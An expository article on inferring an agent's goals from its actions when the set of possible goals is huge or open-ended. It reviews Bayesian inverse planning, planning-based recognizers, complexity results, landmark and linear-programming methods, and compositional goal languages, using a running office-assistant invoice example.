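# Inferring goals from behavior when the possible goals cannot be listed in advance

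## Inferring a goal from actions, and what makes the set of goals open-ended

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Artificial intelligence researchers also call it goal recognition, or plan recognition when the steps matter as well as the goal. Psychologists study the same ability in people as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others. The observed agent is the person or machine acting, and the recognizer is the system that infers the goal. Each goal the recognizer considers as an explanation is called a goal hypothesis, or candidate goal. Its goal space is the set of all goals it could in principle represent.

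A few actions rarely settle the matter, so the usual approach gives each candidate a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

Here G is a goal and O is the observed actions. The prior P(G) is the probability of the goal before any actions are observed, and the posterior P(G | O) is its probability after they are observed. The likelihood P(O | G) is the probability of those actions for an agent that has the goal. The denominator P(O) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every goal in the goal space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

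Suppose an office assistant program observes a user open the March invoices and then filter them by one supplier. Suppose also that the user has one of only three possible goals: preparing a tax return, drawing up a budget, or pursuing a dispute with a supplier.

| Goal | Prior | Opens March invoices | Then filters by one supplier | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
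| Budget | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| Supplier dispute | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.72 |

The products sum to 0.156, which is P(O), and dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior. After the user opens the invoices but before they filter them, the tax return is still more probable than the dispute, at 0.42 compared with 0.33. Filtering by one supplier is seven times as probable in a dispute as in a tax return, so observing it makes the dispute the most probable goal, even though it started as the least probable.

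The likelihoods in the table are made up. A real recognizer could estimate them from logs of past behavior, but that would require records of people pursuing every goal in every situation it might be used in. It could instead derive them from a theory of how agents choose what to do.

### Likelihoods from an approximately rational agent

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, took the second approach. They assumed that people expect an agent to take a reasonably efficient route to its goal, with some noise. In inverse planning, the recognizer models how such an agent would act under each candidate goal and calculates how probable the observed actions would be. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each goal is given those actions.

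The noise follows a standard formula. Write Q(s, a) for the expected cost of reaching the goal from situation s when the agent starts with action a. Then

P(a | s, G) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. An agent that chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The parameter β sets how strict it is. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, whatever it costs; at a very high β the agent nearly always takes the cheapest option. With β = 2, one extra unit of cost makes an action about 7.4 times less probable.

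Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the way. The animation paused at chosen points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some versions the wall had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated goal B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The same path around a solid wall lowered B's rating much less. So the likelihood of a path depends on the routes the agent passed up as well as the one it took, and a recognizer that only matches movements to goals will miss this.

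A model in which the agent has one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 with participants' average judgments, and a model in which the goal can change along the way correlated at 0.97. But a crude heuristic that considers only the dot's latest step reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for that model. Better evidence comes from the trials where the latest step was ambiguous between A and B but the whole path was not. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these trials, as the planning models predicted, while the heuristic rated them about equally likely.

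The possible goals were still listed in advance, however. Three letters were on the screen, and the models assumed that the agent wanted one of them. In Baker and colleagues' formalism, this list comes from the prior, which "sets up a hypothesis space of goals that are realizable in the environment".

### Likelihoods from an off-the-shelf planner

In a small maze, a computer can build a table of the distance from every square to each goal. In larger problems the table will not fit in memory, and the recognizer may also miss some of the actions. Work in AI planning got around both problems by using a classical planner. This program takes the starting facts, the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal, then searches for a short sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

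Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, began with a strict test. A goal remains a candidate only if the shortest plan that includes the observed actions, in order, is no longer than the shortest plan for that goal without this requirement. One of their examples has six lettered blocks in a stack and three candidate words, "year", "yeast" and "tray". The agent lifts T off A, lifts R off E, and picks T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word has 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes those three moves in order, so the test rules out the other two words.

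The trouble with this test is that a single wasted step by the observed agent can eliminate its true goal. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with a probability. For each goal the planner now solves two problems. One asks for the cheapest plan that complies with the observations, at cost c(G, O), and the other for the cheapest plan that does not comply, at cost c(G, not O). The difference between them is

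Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Now treat complying and not complying as the two options of a Boltzmann-rational agent, with weights exp(−β c(G, O)) and exp(−β c(G, not O)). The probability of complying is the first weight divided by the sum of both. Dividing top and bottom by the first weight leaves

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If the observed actions make no difference to the cost, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. If avoiding them would have raised the cost, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises toward one. If they were a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls toward zero. The planner needs no modification. For each observed action, Ramírez and Geffner add an artificial fact to the problem that becomes true only when a plan has performed that action and all the earlier observed actions in order. They then run the planner twice, once to reach the goal with the last of these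 facts true and once to reach it with that fact false.

Comparing with the optimal plan that does not comply with the observations can distinguish goals that comparing with the optimal plan overall cannot. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. The three possible goals all lie above it, one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. The 2009 test cannot tell them apart, because each can be reached by a shortest route that begins with a move up. But an agent bound for the goal straight ahead could avoid that first move only by sidestepping and coming back, whereas the other two goals have equally short routes that begin sideways. With β = 1, the likelihood of the observed move is about 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others.

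In a longer example from the same paper, an agent wanders over an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so the 2009 test would reject all six. After six steps, the cost of reaching goal A is about 11.2 with the observed path and about 8.1 without it, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is about 0.8. With β = 1 again, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, which puts C well ahead without ruling A out. By step 11, the agent's true goal, E, is the only likely one left.

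The method's approximation can make the likelihood inaccurate, because it considers only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that does not, rather than summing over all plans. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, counting plans would give a likelihood of a quarter, but the formula gives a half.

The method also has to run a planner twice for each candidate goal, so in a block-stacking test with 20 candidate words, each inference required solving 40 planning problems. With half the actions observed, an optimal planner took about 1,400 seconds on average and always had the true word among its top candidates. A fast, greedy planner took 53 seconds but did this only 54 percent of the time. These figures come from 2010 hardware and from observations sampled from computer-generated plans, so they are weak evidence about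 real people. The size of the candidate lists matters more here. Across six test domains, the average number of candidate goals ranged from 2 to 20, and Ramírez and Geffner supplied the list in every domain.

### Three ways for the list to fail

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, call a setting open-ended when the set of possible goals is "large or potentially infinite". Large sets and infinite sets cause different problems, and a third case is worse than either. Distinguishing the three cases is useful because a remedy for one may not work for the others.

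**The list is finite but exponentially long.** Goals are often combinations. In the planning formalism, for example, a goal is any set of facts, so n facts allow up to 2ⁿ goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a milder case from the same block-stacking game, where 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. One game set in Minecraft has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

What breaks here is the denominator. The prior is well defined, and so is the likelihood of any single goal that the recognizer picks up and examines. It simply cannot finish the sum. With G goals, a planning budget of B per step and T observed steps, exact inference takes time proportional to G × B × T, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show. That is linear in G, which sounds harmless until G itself explodes. Suppose the office user wants to settle accounts with some subset of 40 suppliers. There are about 1.1 trillion subsets,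 and at a millisecond each the assistant would need 35 years to score them all. (How far cleverer methods can beat brute enumeration is a question for complexity theory.)

Comparing two goals is still easy because the denominator cancels. The dispute is 5.6 times as probable as the tax return, whatever else is on the list. But the assistant cannot tell from that ratio whether either goal is probable, or whether another of the trillion goals is far more probable.

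**The set of possible goals is infinite because goals can be composed.** According to Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, existing recognizers mostly treat a goal as one combination of facts that should hold at the end. People also want things to happen in an order, or to keep happening until something else does. An office user might want to check one month after another until a mismatch turns up, and then write to the supplier. Pereira and colleagues express such goals in a temporal logic with operators for "not", "and", "next" and "until". Any formula can be part of a larger one, so there is no limit to how long a goal can be. Infinitely many of these goals also differ in meaning, since "the report is finished after exactly n steps" is a different goal for every n. Their recognizer still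 receives a finite set of candidates to choose among.

The first problem with composing goals into longer ones without limit is that a recognizer can no longer treat all goals as equally probable. With three goals and no information, it can give each a probability of one third. With infinitely many, any equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one, and probabilities of zero would add up to zero. Some goals therefore have to start out more probable than others, and the natural choice is to make longer goals less probable.

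That choice matters because likelihood alone favors elaborate goals. Baker and colleagues note that a sequence of subgoals can fit any observed path as closely as one likes. For example, a person who walks home with a small detour could have meant to visit each paving stone they stepped on. In another of their maze experiments, 23 people inferred an intermediate stop when the detours were long and passed through the same spot from different starting points, but not when the deviations were small. A model that allowed one subgoal, with a penalty in prior probability, correlated with their judgments at 0.96, compared with −0.03 for a model that allowed only a single final goal. Because the experiment tested a penalty for one subgoal on a small grid, it supports the general idea of a penalty but does not establish how large the penalty should be when goals can nest without limit.

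Nobody can list every possible goal in advance. A user who opens the March invoices may suspect a colleague of approving fake ones, or may be looking for the phone number of a plumber they once liked. A designer could add both goals to the list, but somebody would soon have another that was missing. A richer grammar does not solve this, because a grammar can only combine the facts it starts with. If the software has no fact that represents a colleague's honesty, it cannot form a goal about that honesty by joining other facts with "and" and "until".

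This failure is in G itself, on which every term of Bayes' rule depends. A missing goal has, in effect, a prior of zero, and because the rule multiplies by the prior, no evidence can raise it. The recognizer can't compute a likelihood for the missing goal either, because the planner has nothing to aim at. The denominator also becomes a sum over the wrong set of goals. In the invoice example, removing only the supplier dispute from the list leaves products of 0.020 for the tax return and 0.024 for the budget. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.45 and 0.55. These look valid and add up to one, but nothing in them shows that the true explanation is missing.

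By this division, the block-stacking game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is open-ended only in that its list of goals is long. The goals are words from a dictionary, and the researchers could run exact inference over all 145 to 807 valid words in each round as a comparison. The game is therefore a good test of whether a recognizer can avoid enumerating its goals, but it doesn't test how the recognizer handles a goal outside its vocabulary.

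These failures matter more when an assistant acts on its inferences than when it only observes. With the full list of goals, the office assistant would probably fetch the user's correspondence with the supplier, which is useful if there is a dispute and a small nuisance otherwise. If the dispute is missing from the list, the assistant opens a budget template. A cautious designer might let it act only when some goal has a probability above one half, but the budget goal, at 0.55, would still qualify. The rule guards against uncertainty among the listed goals but not against the omission of a goal. The potential harm grows with what the assistant may do unasked. Opening a template wastes a few seconds, while sorting the year's invoices into budget categories could make it hard to find the records that the user needs for the dispute.

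## Estimating how hard the inference will be

A designer worried about leaving out the true goal can list more candidates, but each added goal takes time to score. The total time depends on the time per goal and the number of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat these two factors separately, reviewing methods that make inference over a fixed set of goals practical before they turn to large or infinite sets. Most of the theorems below concern only one of the two factors.

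Complexity theory studies how computing time grows with the size of a problem. A problem is usually called tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate how much worse exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, is. For an input of size 20, n² steps take 4 milliseconds and 2ⁿ steps take about 10 seconds. For an input of size 50, they take 25 milliseconds and about 357 years.

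### Plan libraries and task hierarchies

Many recognizers work from a plan library, a collection of known ways to reach each goal. In the 1980s Henry Kautz proposed that such a recognizer should look for the smallest set of plans that accounts for all the observed actions. Suppose the office user opens the March invoices, phones the bank and emails a supplier. Filing a tax return could explain the first two actions, and settling a supplier dispute could explain the first and last, so these two plans would account for all three. But if tracing a missing payment explains all three by itself, the recognizer selects that plan.

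Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Some restricted versions of the problem are much easier. *Getting Serious about Parsing Plans* (Vilain, 1990) treats the plan library as a grammar, with goals as sentences and actions as words. If the grammar is context-free, standard algorithms can parse a sequence of actions in time proportional to the cube of its length. This works if the person finishes one plan before starting another. If a user answers a question about the budget halfway through a dispute, the actions from the two plans are mixed together,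 and an ordinary parser can't separate them.

Christopher Geib, in *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (2004), examined how many explanations a recognizer has to keep while it waits for more actions. The number depends heavily on whether different plans begin with the same steps. Suppose opening a month's invoices could be the start of any of three plans, and the user opens twelve months in a row. If each opening could start a separate plan, there are 3¹², or 531,441, explanations. If opening invoices could start only one plan, there would be one explanation. The plan library can be the same size in both cases, so its size is a poor guide to how much computation recognition will take.

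Researchers often write plan libraries as hierarchical task networks (HTNs), in which tasks break down into smaller tasks and eventually into actions. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of a trip, in which the traveler has to leave the house before covering the distance but can leave by the stairs or the elevator. Plan verification is the problem of deciding whether the tasks can be broken down and ordered to produce a given sequence of actions.

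In classical planning, checking a plan is easy. A program runs through the actions and confirms that each is possible when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking a plan is NP-complete for HTNs. This is true even for very simple HTN problems, and even if the program already knows that the actions can be carried out in the given order, because it must still work out which action belongs to which task.

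That result applies even to a recognizer with one candidate goal and a complete record of the actions, because checking whether the record fits the goal is plan verification. Shortening the list of goals therefore cannot remove this difficulty.

### Scoring one goal with a planner

Recognizers that use a planner instead of a library must solve a harder problem for each goal. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) consider a recognizer that finds two plans for each candidate goal, the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that need not include them. It selects the goals for which the difference in cost between the two plans is smallest. They state that computing this selection is PSPACE-complete.

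PSPACE, which contains all of NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Planning is one of them because a problem with a short description can require a plan too long to serve as a quickly checkable proof. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time, 20 disks need at least 1,048,575 moves.

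The proof by Meneguzzi and colleagues builds on Bäckström and Nebel's 1993 result that planning is PSPACE-complete in the formalism the proof uses. (Tom Bylander published the corresponding result for STRIPS, another standard planning formalism, in 1994.) So finding the lowest-cost plan for each goal is PSPACE-complete. Requiring the plan to include the observed actions makes the problem no harder, because Ramírez and Geffner's artificial facts turn it into an ordinary planning problem. Both costs can therefore be computed within PSPACE, and computing at least one of them is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

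Goal recognition is at least as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, even if a recognizer can compare costs without computing them. Suppose there are two candidate goals, one that is already true at the start and another, G, that may be impossible to reach. If the recognizer has not yet observed any actions, every reachable goal has a cost difference of zero, so G belongs in the answer exactly when some plan reaches it. A recognizer that always answered correctly would therefore also decide whether a plan exists, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Since there are only two candidates, the difficulty must come from planning rather than from the number of goals.

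### Inferring several goals at once

In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues analyzed the Bayesian models of Baker and colleagues with one fixed goal, with a goal that changes along the way, and with subgoals that serve a larger goal. Under certain assumptions, a program can find the most probable goals in each model in polynomial time.

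The reason is the structure of the models. Each is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Its treewidth is roughly the number of variables a program has to process together. Blokpoel and colleagues showed that the treewidths of the three models are at most 4, 5 and 6, however many actions the recognizer observes. They also assumed a fixed limit on how many values each variable can take, which for a goal variable is the length of the candidate list.

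If the agent can pursue several goals at the same time, and any action may depend on all of them, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. Blokpoel and colleagues proved this starting from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves at most three variables.

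The proof turns any 3SAT problem into a goal inference problem. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks. Each condition becomes an action that the agent takes exactly when its goals satisfy the condition. The recognizer observes all of these actions, so a combination of goals can explain the observations only if it satisfies every condition. Finding an explanation therefore solves the 3SAT problem.

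One example in the proof has five goals and two actions. The agent takes the first action if it has goal 1, or lacks goal 2, or lacks goal 3. It takes the second if it has goal 3 or goal 4, or lacks goal 5. Observing each action rules out 4 of the 32 possible combinations of goals, and the two sets of 4 don't overlap, so 24 remain. This is easy to work out by hand, but with hundreds of goals and overlapping conditions, no known method finds a remaining combination quickly in every case.

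A problem that is hard in general can still have easy special cases. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some quantity k if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size and c is a constant. The function f can grow exponentially or faster, but it depends only on k, so large inputs are manageable as long as k stays small.

Zeppi and Blokpoel summarize 2013 results from Blokpoel's group on when inference is tractable. It is tractable if each goal variable has few possible values and either the agent pursues few goals at once or the most probable explanation has a probability close to one. A short record of a simple activity can still be hard to interpret, because having few observed actions, few actions available at each step and few values per goal variable is not enough to make inference tractable. The same is true if the number of goals is small instead of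 the number of values per goal variable.

Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that every known positive result requires each goal variable to have few possible values. An open-ended goal space has no such limit. They asked how people infer goals so quickly, and considered whether shared habits and norms make other people's goals easier to infer. None of the mechanisms they examined would keep the number of possible goals small. They suggest that some other process might select the relevant goals, but determining relevance is itself a notoriously hard problem.

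The condition that one explanation be highly probable is also difficult to rely on. Suppose the office user might be settling accounts with any of 40 suppliers, and the recognizer's inference is certain for 35 of them and a coin toss for each of the other five. No complete combination then has a probability above 1/32, or about 0.03, even though only five accounts are uncertain.

### Approximate answers and typical cases

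Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation is not a general remedy when the exact answer is hard to compute. Computer scientists have proved that many intractable Bayesian computations are also intractable to approximate.

The 3SAT construction shows why accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose a program is guaranteed to find a combination at least one hundredth as probable as the best one. Combinations that break a condition have a probability of zero, so whenever all the conditions can be satisfied together, the program has to return a combination that satisfies them, which solves the original 3SAT problem. The same is true if the guarantee is only one millionth.

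Random sampling has the same problem. If only one combination of 40 yes-or-no goals fits the actions, a program that draws combinations uniformly needs about 1.1 trillion draws on average to find it. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that computing posterior probabilities is intractable in general for both exact and sampling algorithms. Exact computation becomes tractable if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, but he says less is known about which conditions would make approximation tractable.

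How hard approximate inference is depends on what "approximate" means. Computer scientists usually mean that the answer's value is guaranteed to be within some bound of the best possible value (Kwisthout, 2015). A method without such a guarantee can still work well on the problems it is used for in practice. In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij propose looking for restrictions on the inputs that make a particular kind of approximation tractable. Someone building a recognizer that uses sampling therefore hasn't established how much computation inference will take until they also say what makes their inputs easier than the worst case.

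The hardness results show only that no algorithm is fast on every input, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory. Most inputs, or at least those in a particular office, could still be fast to solve. The 3SAT proof relies on actions that depend on goals in awkward, overlapping ways, and people's actual goals may rarely be like that. Complexity theory also describes how running time grows with input size, so a designer can't use it to predict how long 12 goals will take on a particular computer. They have to measure that, preferably with records from the setting where they will use the recognizer.

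### Cheaper scores for each goal

Several methods reduce the computation needed to score each goal by avoiding a full search for plans. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. Its recognizer extracts the landmarks for each candidate goal and computes the fraction the agent has already achieved. A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that few other candidates share.

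In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. It puts E on D, which both RED and BED require, and then picks up R from the table. Every plan for RED includes holding R, but a plan for BED or SAD can leave R where it is, so this landmark favors RED before the agent has finished the word.

Finding landmarks takes a lot of computation in theory, but Pereira and colleagues report that programs can extract informative sets of them efficiently in practice. They also use landmarks as a filter, discarding candidate goals with few of their landmarks achieved and passing the rest to a slower method. The main weakness is that when the recognizer misses most of the actions, the few it observes may not involve any landmark, in which case the candidates get similar scores.

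Meneguzzi and colleagues use a linear program to find how many times each action should occur to minimize the total cost, subject to linear conditions that every real plan must meet. For example, if the goal cannot be reached without at least one action from a certain set, the counts must include at least one of them. A second version also requires the counts to include the observed actions. The recognizer solves both versions for each goal and compares the costs, much as Ramírez and Geffner compare plans.

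The program ignores the order of the actions and allows fractional counts, so its solution may not correspond to any real plan. These simplifications let a computer solve it in polynomial time. Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that the solution's cost never exceeds that of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions. If the program has no solution for a goal, the recognizer can safely discard that goal.

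The same approach can allow for sensor errors. In one example, one of eight observed actions is spurious, and each of two goals has a plan cost of 3 without the observations. If the plan has to include all eight actions, the cost is 13 for the true goal and 11 for the other, so the recognizer picks the wrong one. If the plan may leave out one action, the cost is 7 for the true goal and 9 for the other, so the recognizer picks the true goal.

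Meneguzzi and colleagues tested their method on 8,288 recognition problems in 12 planning domains. They measured agreement as the number of goals in both the recognizer's answer and a reference answer, divided by the number in either. For efficient plans without sensor errors, average agreement was 0.71 when the recognizer observed 10 percent of the actions and 0.91 when it observed them all. A planner generated all the plans, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would infer people's goals.

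A score that takes less computation makes each goal faster to evaluate, but the total time still grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate goals. On the problems with inefficient plans and sensor errors, the block-stacking domain had 20 candidate goals and took about 1.5 seconds per problem. The other domains averaged between 6 and 10 candidates and took between 0.4 and 1 second. This works out to roughly 0.06 to 0.12 seconds per goal in every domain.

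Other recognizers that score every candidate have the same limitation. Pereira and colleagues note that their recognizer for temporal goals calls a planner once per candidate, while Ramírez and Geffner's method calls it twice, and that their recognizer's computation grows linearly with the number of candidates. But each new optional subgoal doubles the number of candidates.

If an agent may want any subset of 20 optional subgoals, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidate goals. Scoring each goal with two planner calls of 0.1 seconds each would take about 2.4 days in total. The table compares this with the time needed at 0.07 seconds per goal, which is typical of the linear-programming tests, and with a hypothetical scorer a hundred times faster than the planner.

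| Optional subgoals | Candidate goals | At 0.2 seconds each | At 0.07 seconds each | At 0.002 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 days | 20 hours | 35 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 6.8 years | 2.4 years | 25 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7,000 years | 2,400 years | 70 years |

Each extra subgoal doubles the number of combinations to score, so making the scorer a hundred times faster allows fewer than seven extra subgoals in the same time, since 2⁷ is 128. Spreading the work over a thousand computers allows about ten. Both help if the list is fixed and the recognizer is slightly too slow, but neither makes it practical to score every combination of 40 suppliers.

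### What a builder can restrict

Limiting how many goals the agent pursues at once can make the list far shorter. If the office user settles at most three of the 40 accounts at a time, there are only 10,701 combinations, including the empty one. Two planner calls for each would take about 36 minutes, and the hypothetical faster scorer would take 21 seconds.

Sometimes the builder can keep all the combinations without scoring each one. If the decision to settle one account is independent of the others, and each observed action depends on only one account, the recognizer can treat the 40 accounts as separate yes-or-no questions. It then needs 80 likelihoods instead of 1.1 trillion. This is an extreme case of low treewidth. Treating the accounts separately becomes inaccurate when one action serves several of them, such as a single bank transfer that pays five suppliers. The builder can handle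 a few such overlaps by considering the affected accounts together, but the amount of computation doubles with each account added to the group.

It helps if the early steps in a plan library distinguish one plan from another. The builder can't change what users do, but can often choose what the software records. "Opened invoices" may fit every accounting task, while "opened invoices from a link in a supplier's complaint" fits very few, so recording the link leaves fewer explanations to keep.

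Limiting planning effort reduces the computing time per goal, but it changes the likelihoods if the observed agent plans further ahead than the recognizer does. The builder can also score only a few candidates that the actions suggest, instead of the whole list. Twenty candidates at 0.2 seconds each take four seconds, however many other goals are possible.

Any restriction on the list of candidate goals can exclude the true goal. With a limit of three accounts, for example, the list omits the goal of a user who is settling four. Before setting the limit, the builder should check how long the computation takes and use past records to find how often users settle more than three accounts at once.

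## Choosing a language in which goals can be composed

A builder can replace the list of goals with a grammar, made up of a few basic goals and rules for combining them. Every expression the rules can produce is a candidate goal. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) uses the connectives "and", "or" and "then". These are enough to describe someone who wants either coffee with milk or just tea, and then a scone.

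For the office user, let the basic goals be checking the invoices, writing to the supplier and paying the bill. A goal is either one of these or two goals joined by a connective. Joined goals can themselves be joined, so this small grammar defines infinitely many candidates.

Giving each rule a probability turns the grammar into a prior over goals. Suppose a goal is basic with probability 0.7, and otherwise consists of two goals joined by one of three connectives, each with probability 0.1. If the three basic goals are equally probable, "write" has a prior of 0.7/3, or about 0.23, and "check then write" has a prior of 0.1 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.0054. Each added basic goal makes an expression about 43 times less probable. The prior has to be unequal because infinitely many goals cannot all have the same probability. About 94 percent of the probability falls on the 11,451 expressions with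 four basic goals or fewer.

The probabilities of the joining rules, which total 0.3 here, shouldn't add up to more than one half. Above that, an expression has some chance of growing forever, so the probabilities of the finite expressions add up to less than one.

### What different kinds of expression can describe

The planners in the earlier sections mostly represented goals as conjunctions of facts. Temporal logic, programs that compute a score, and ordinary sentences can each express goals that a conjunction cannot.

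| Representation | Example | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of facts | Invoices checked and email sent | Which facts hold at the end | Order, alternatives, things to avoid on the way |
| Temporal logic | No email until the check is complete | Order, alternatives, things to avoid | Degrees of success |
| Reward-producing program | Ten points for the basket, two for each broken box | Counts, bonuses, degrees of success | Goals with no clear test of success |
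| Free text | Do well in school | Anything a person can put into words | An exact test, until someone translates it |

A user who checks the invoices and then emails the supplier ends in the same state as one who emails first and checks later, so a conjunction of conditions on the final state can't distinguish their goals. Temporal logic can express the order, but a trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) gives "run as fast as possible" as a goal that a yes-or-no test cannot encode, but adds that a designer can often restate such goals. For example, if a runner risks losing at every step, the goal "win the race" also gives it a reason to run fast.

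### Scoring a temporal formula against a trajectory

Take the instruction "Write to the supplier, but check the invoices first, and don't pay anything." Three facts matter at each step: whether the user has checked the invoices, written to the supplier, or paid. Linear temporal logic combines such facts with operators about time. On a finite trajectory, starting from a given step:

- "eventually p" is true if p holds at that step or a later one;
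- "always p" is true if p holds at that step and every later one;
- "p until q" is true if q holds at that step or a later one, and p holds at every step before q does.

The instruction becomes

eventually written AND ((not written) until checked) AND always (not paid)

Here is a trajectory that satisfies it.

| Step | What the user does | Checked | Written | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | no | no | no |
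| 1 | Opens the invoices | no | no | no |
| 2 | Finishes checking them | yes | no | no |
| 3 | Emails the supplier | yes | yes | no |

"Written" is true at step 3, so the "eventually" clause is true. "Checked" first becomes true at step 2, and "written" is false at steps 0 and 1, so the "until" clause is true. "Paid" is false throughout. If the user had sent the email at step 2 and finished checking at step 3, the "until" clause would be false, and so would the whole formula.

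A recognizer usually has to judge an unfinished trajectory. After step 2 the formula is false because the user hasn't written the email yet, but it can still come true. If the user writes the email before checking the invoices, the formula can never come true. A program can distinguish these cases by converting the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as the facts change. Here it needs four states: neither task done, invoices checked, instruction satisfied so far, and instruction broken.

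Pereira and colleagues add the automaton's state to the planning problem. The temporal goal then becomes an ordinary goal of finishing with the automaton in an accepting state, which an existing planner can handle. They work in nondeterministic domains, where an action can have several outcomes, so the planner returns a policy that gives an action for each situation that might come up. In one of these domains, an agent drives between numbered locations and any move may cause a flat tire.

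For each observed action, their recognizer computes how many steps remain on average before the policy reaches the goal, and goals with fewer remaining steps score better. Actions that do not occur in the policy get a large penalty. In one example, the candidate destinations are 51, 33 and 15, and the recognizer observes a move from 11 to 21 and a tire change at 22. The posterior is about 0.52 for location 33 (the true destination), 0.47 for location 15, and close to zero for location 51. But the tire change lies on the way to both 33 and 15, and 33 scores higher only because it is nearer. An agent bound for 15 could have produced the same two observations, and the recognizer would still have wrongly favored 33.

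Pereira and colleagues tested the method in six domains, with about 390 problems for each of six types of goal. Problems whose temporal goals had an ordering constraint had four candidate goals on average, some differing only in the order of the same two facts. On these problems, the recognizer identified the true goal 68 percent of the time after observing a tenth of the actions, or about two per problem. This rose to 84 percent with 30 percent of the actions and 94 percent with all of them. For "until" goals, the figures were 79, 91 and 97 percent.

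These are good results for distinguishing orders, although planners generated all the behavior and the recognizer had information about which actions the agent preferred. Each problem took roughly two to four minutes. The recognizer was given its candidate formulas, so the experiment does not show how to find them.

### Goals as programs

People's goals can often be met to different degrees. Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected goals of this kind for *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers then translated each of the 98 games in the final dataset by hand into a program with two required parts. One lists conditions to track, such as a thrown ball landing in a bin, and the other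 computes a score from how often those conditions occur. An interpreter can run the program on a record of someone's actions and return the score.

Ignoring which objects were involved, the five most common structures in the games made up 47.5 percent of all occurrences, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. A prior for such goals has to favor familiar parts while leaving some probability for unfamiliar ones.

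Davidson and colleagues also built a system that generates new games. It scores each game on 89 features, such as the size of the game's program and whether any of its conditions are redundant. They fitted the features' weights so that people's games would score higher than copies with a randomly regenerated part. A hundred new participants then rated people's games and generated ones without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same broad types as people's games received similar ratings to them on all seven measures. The raters found games of types that no earlier participant had invented less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play.

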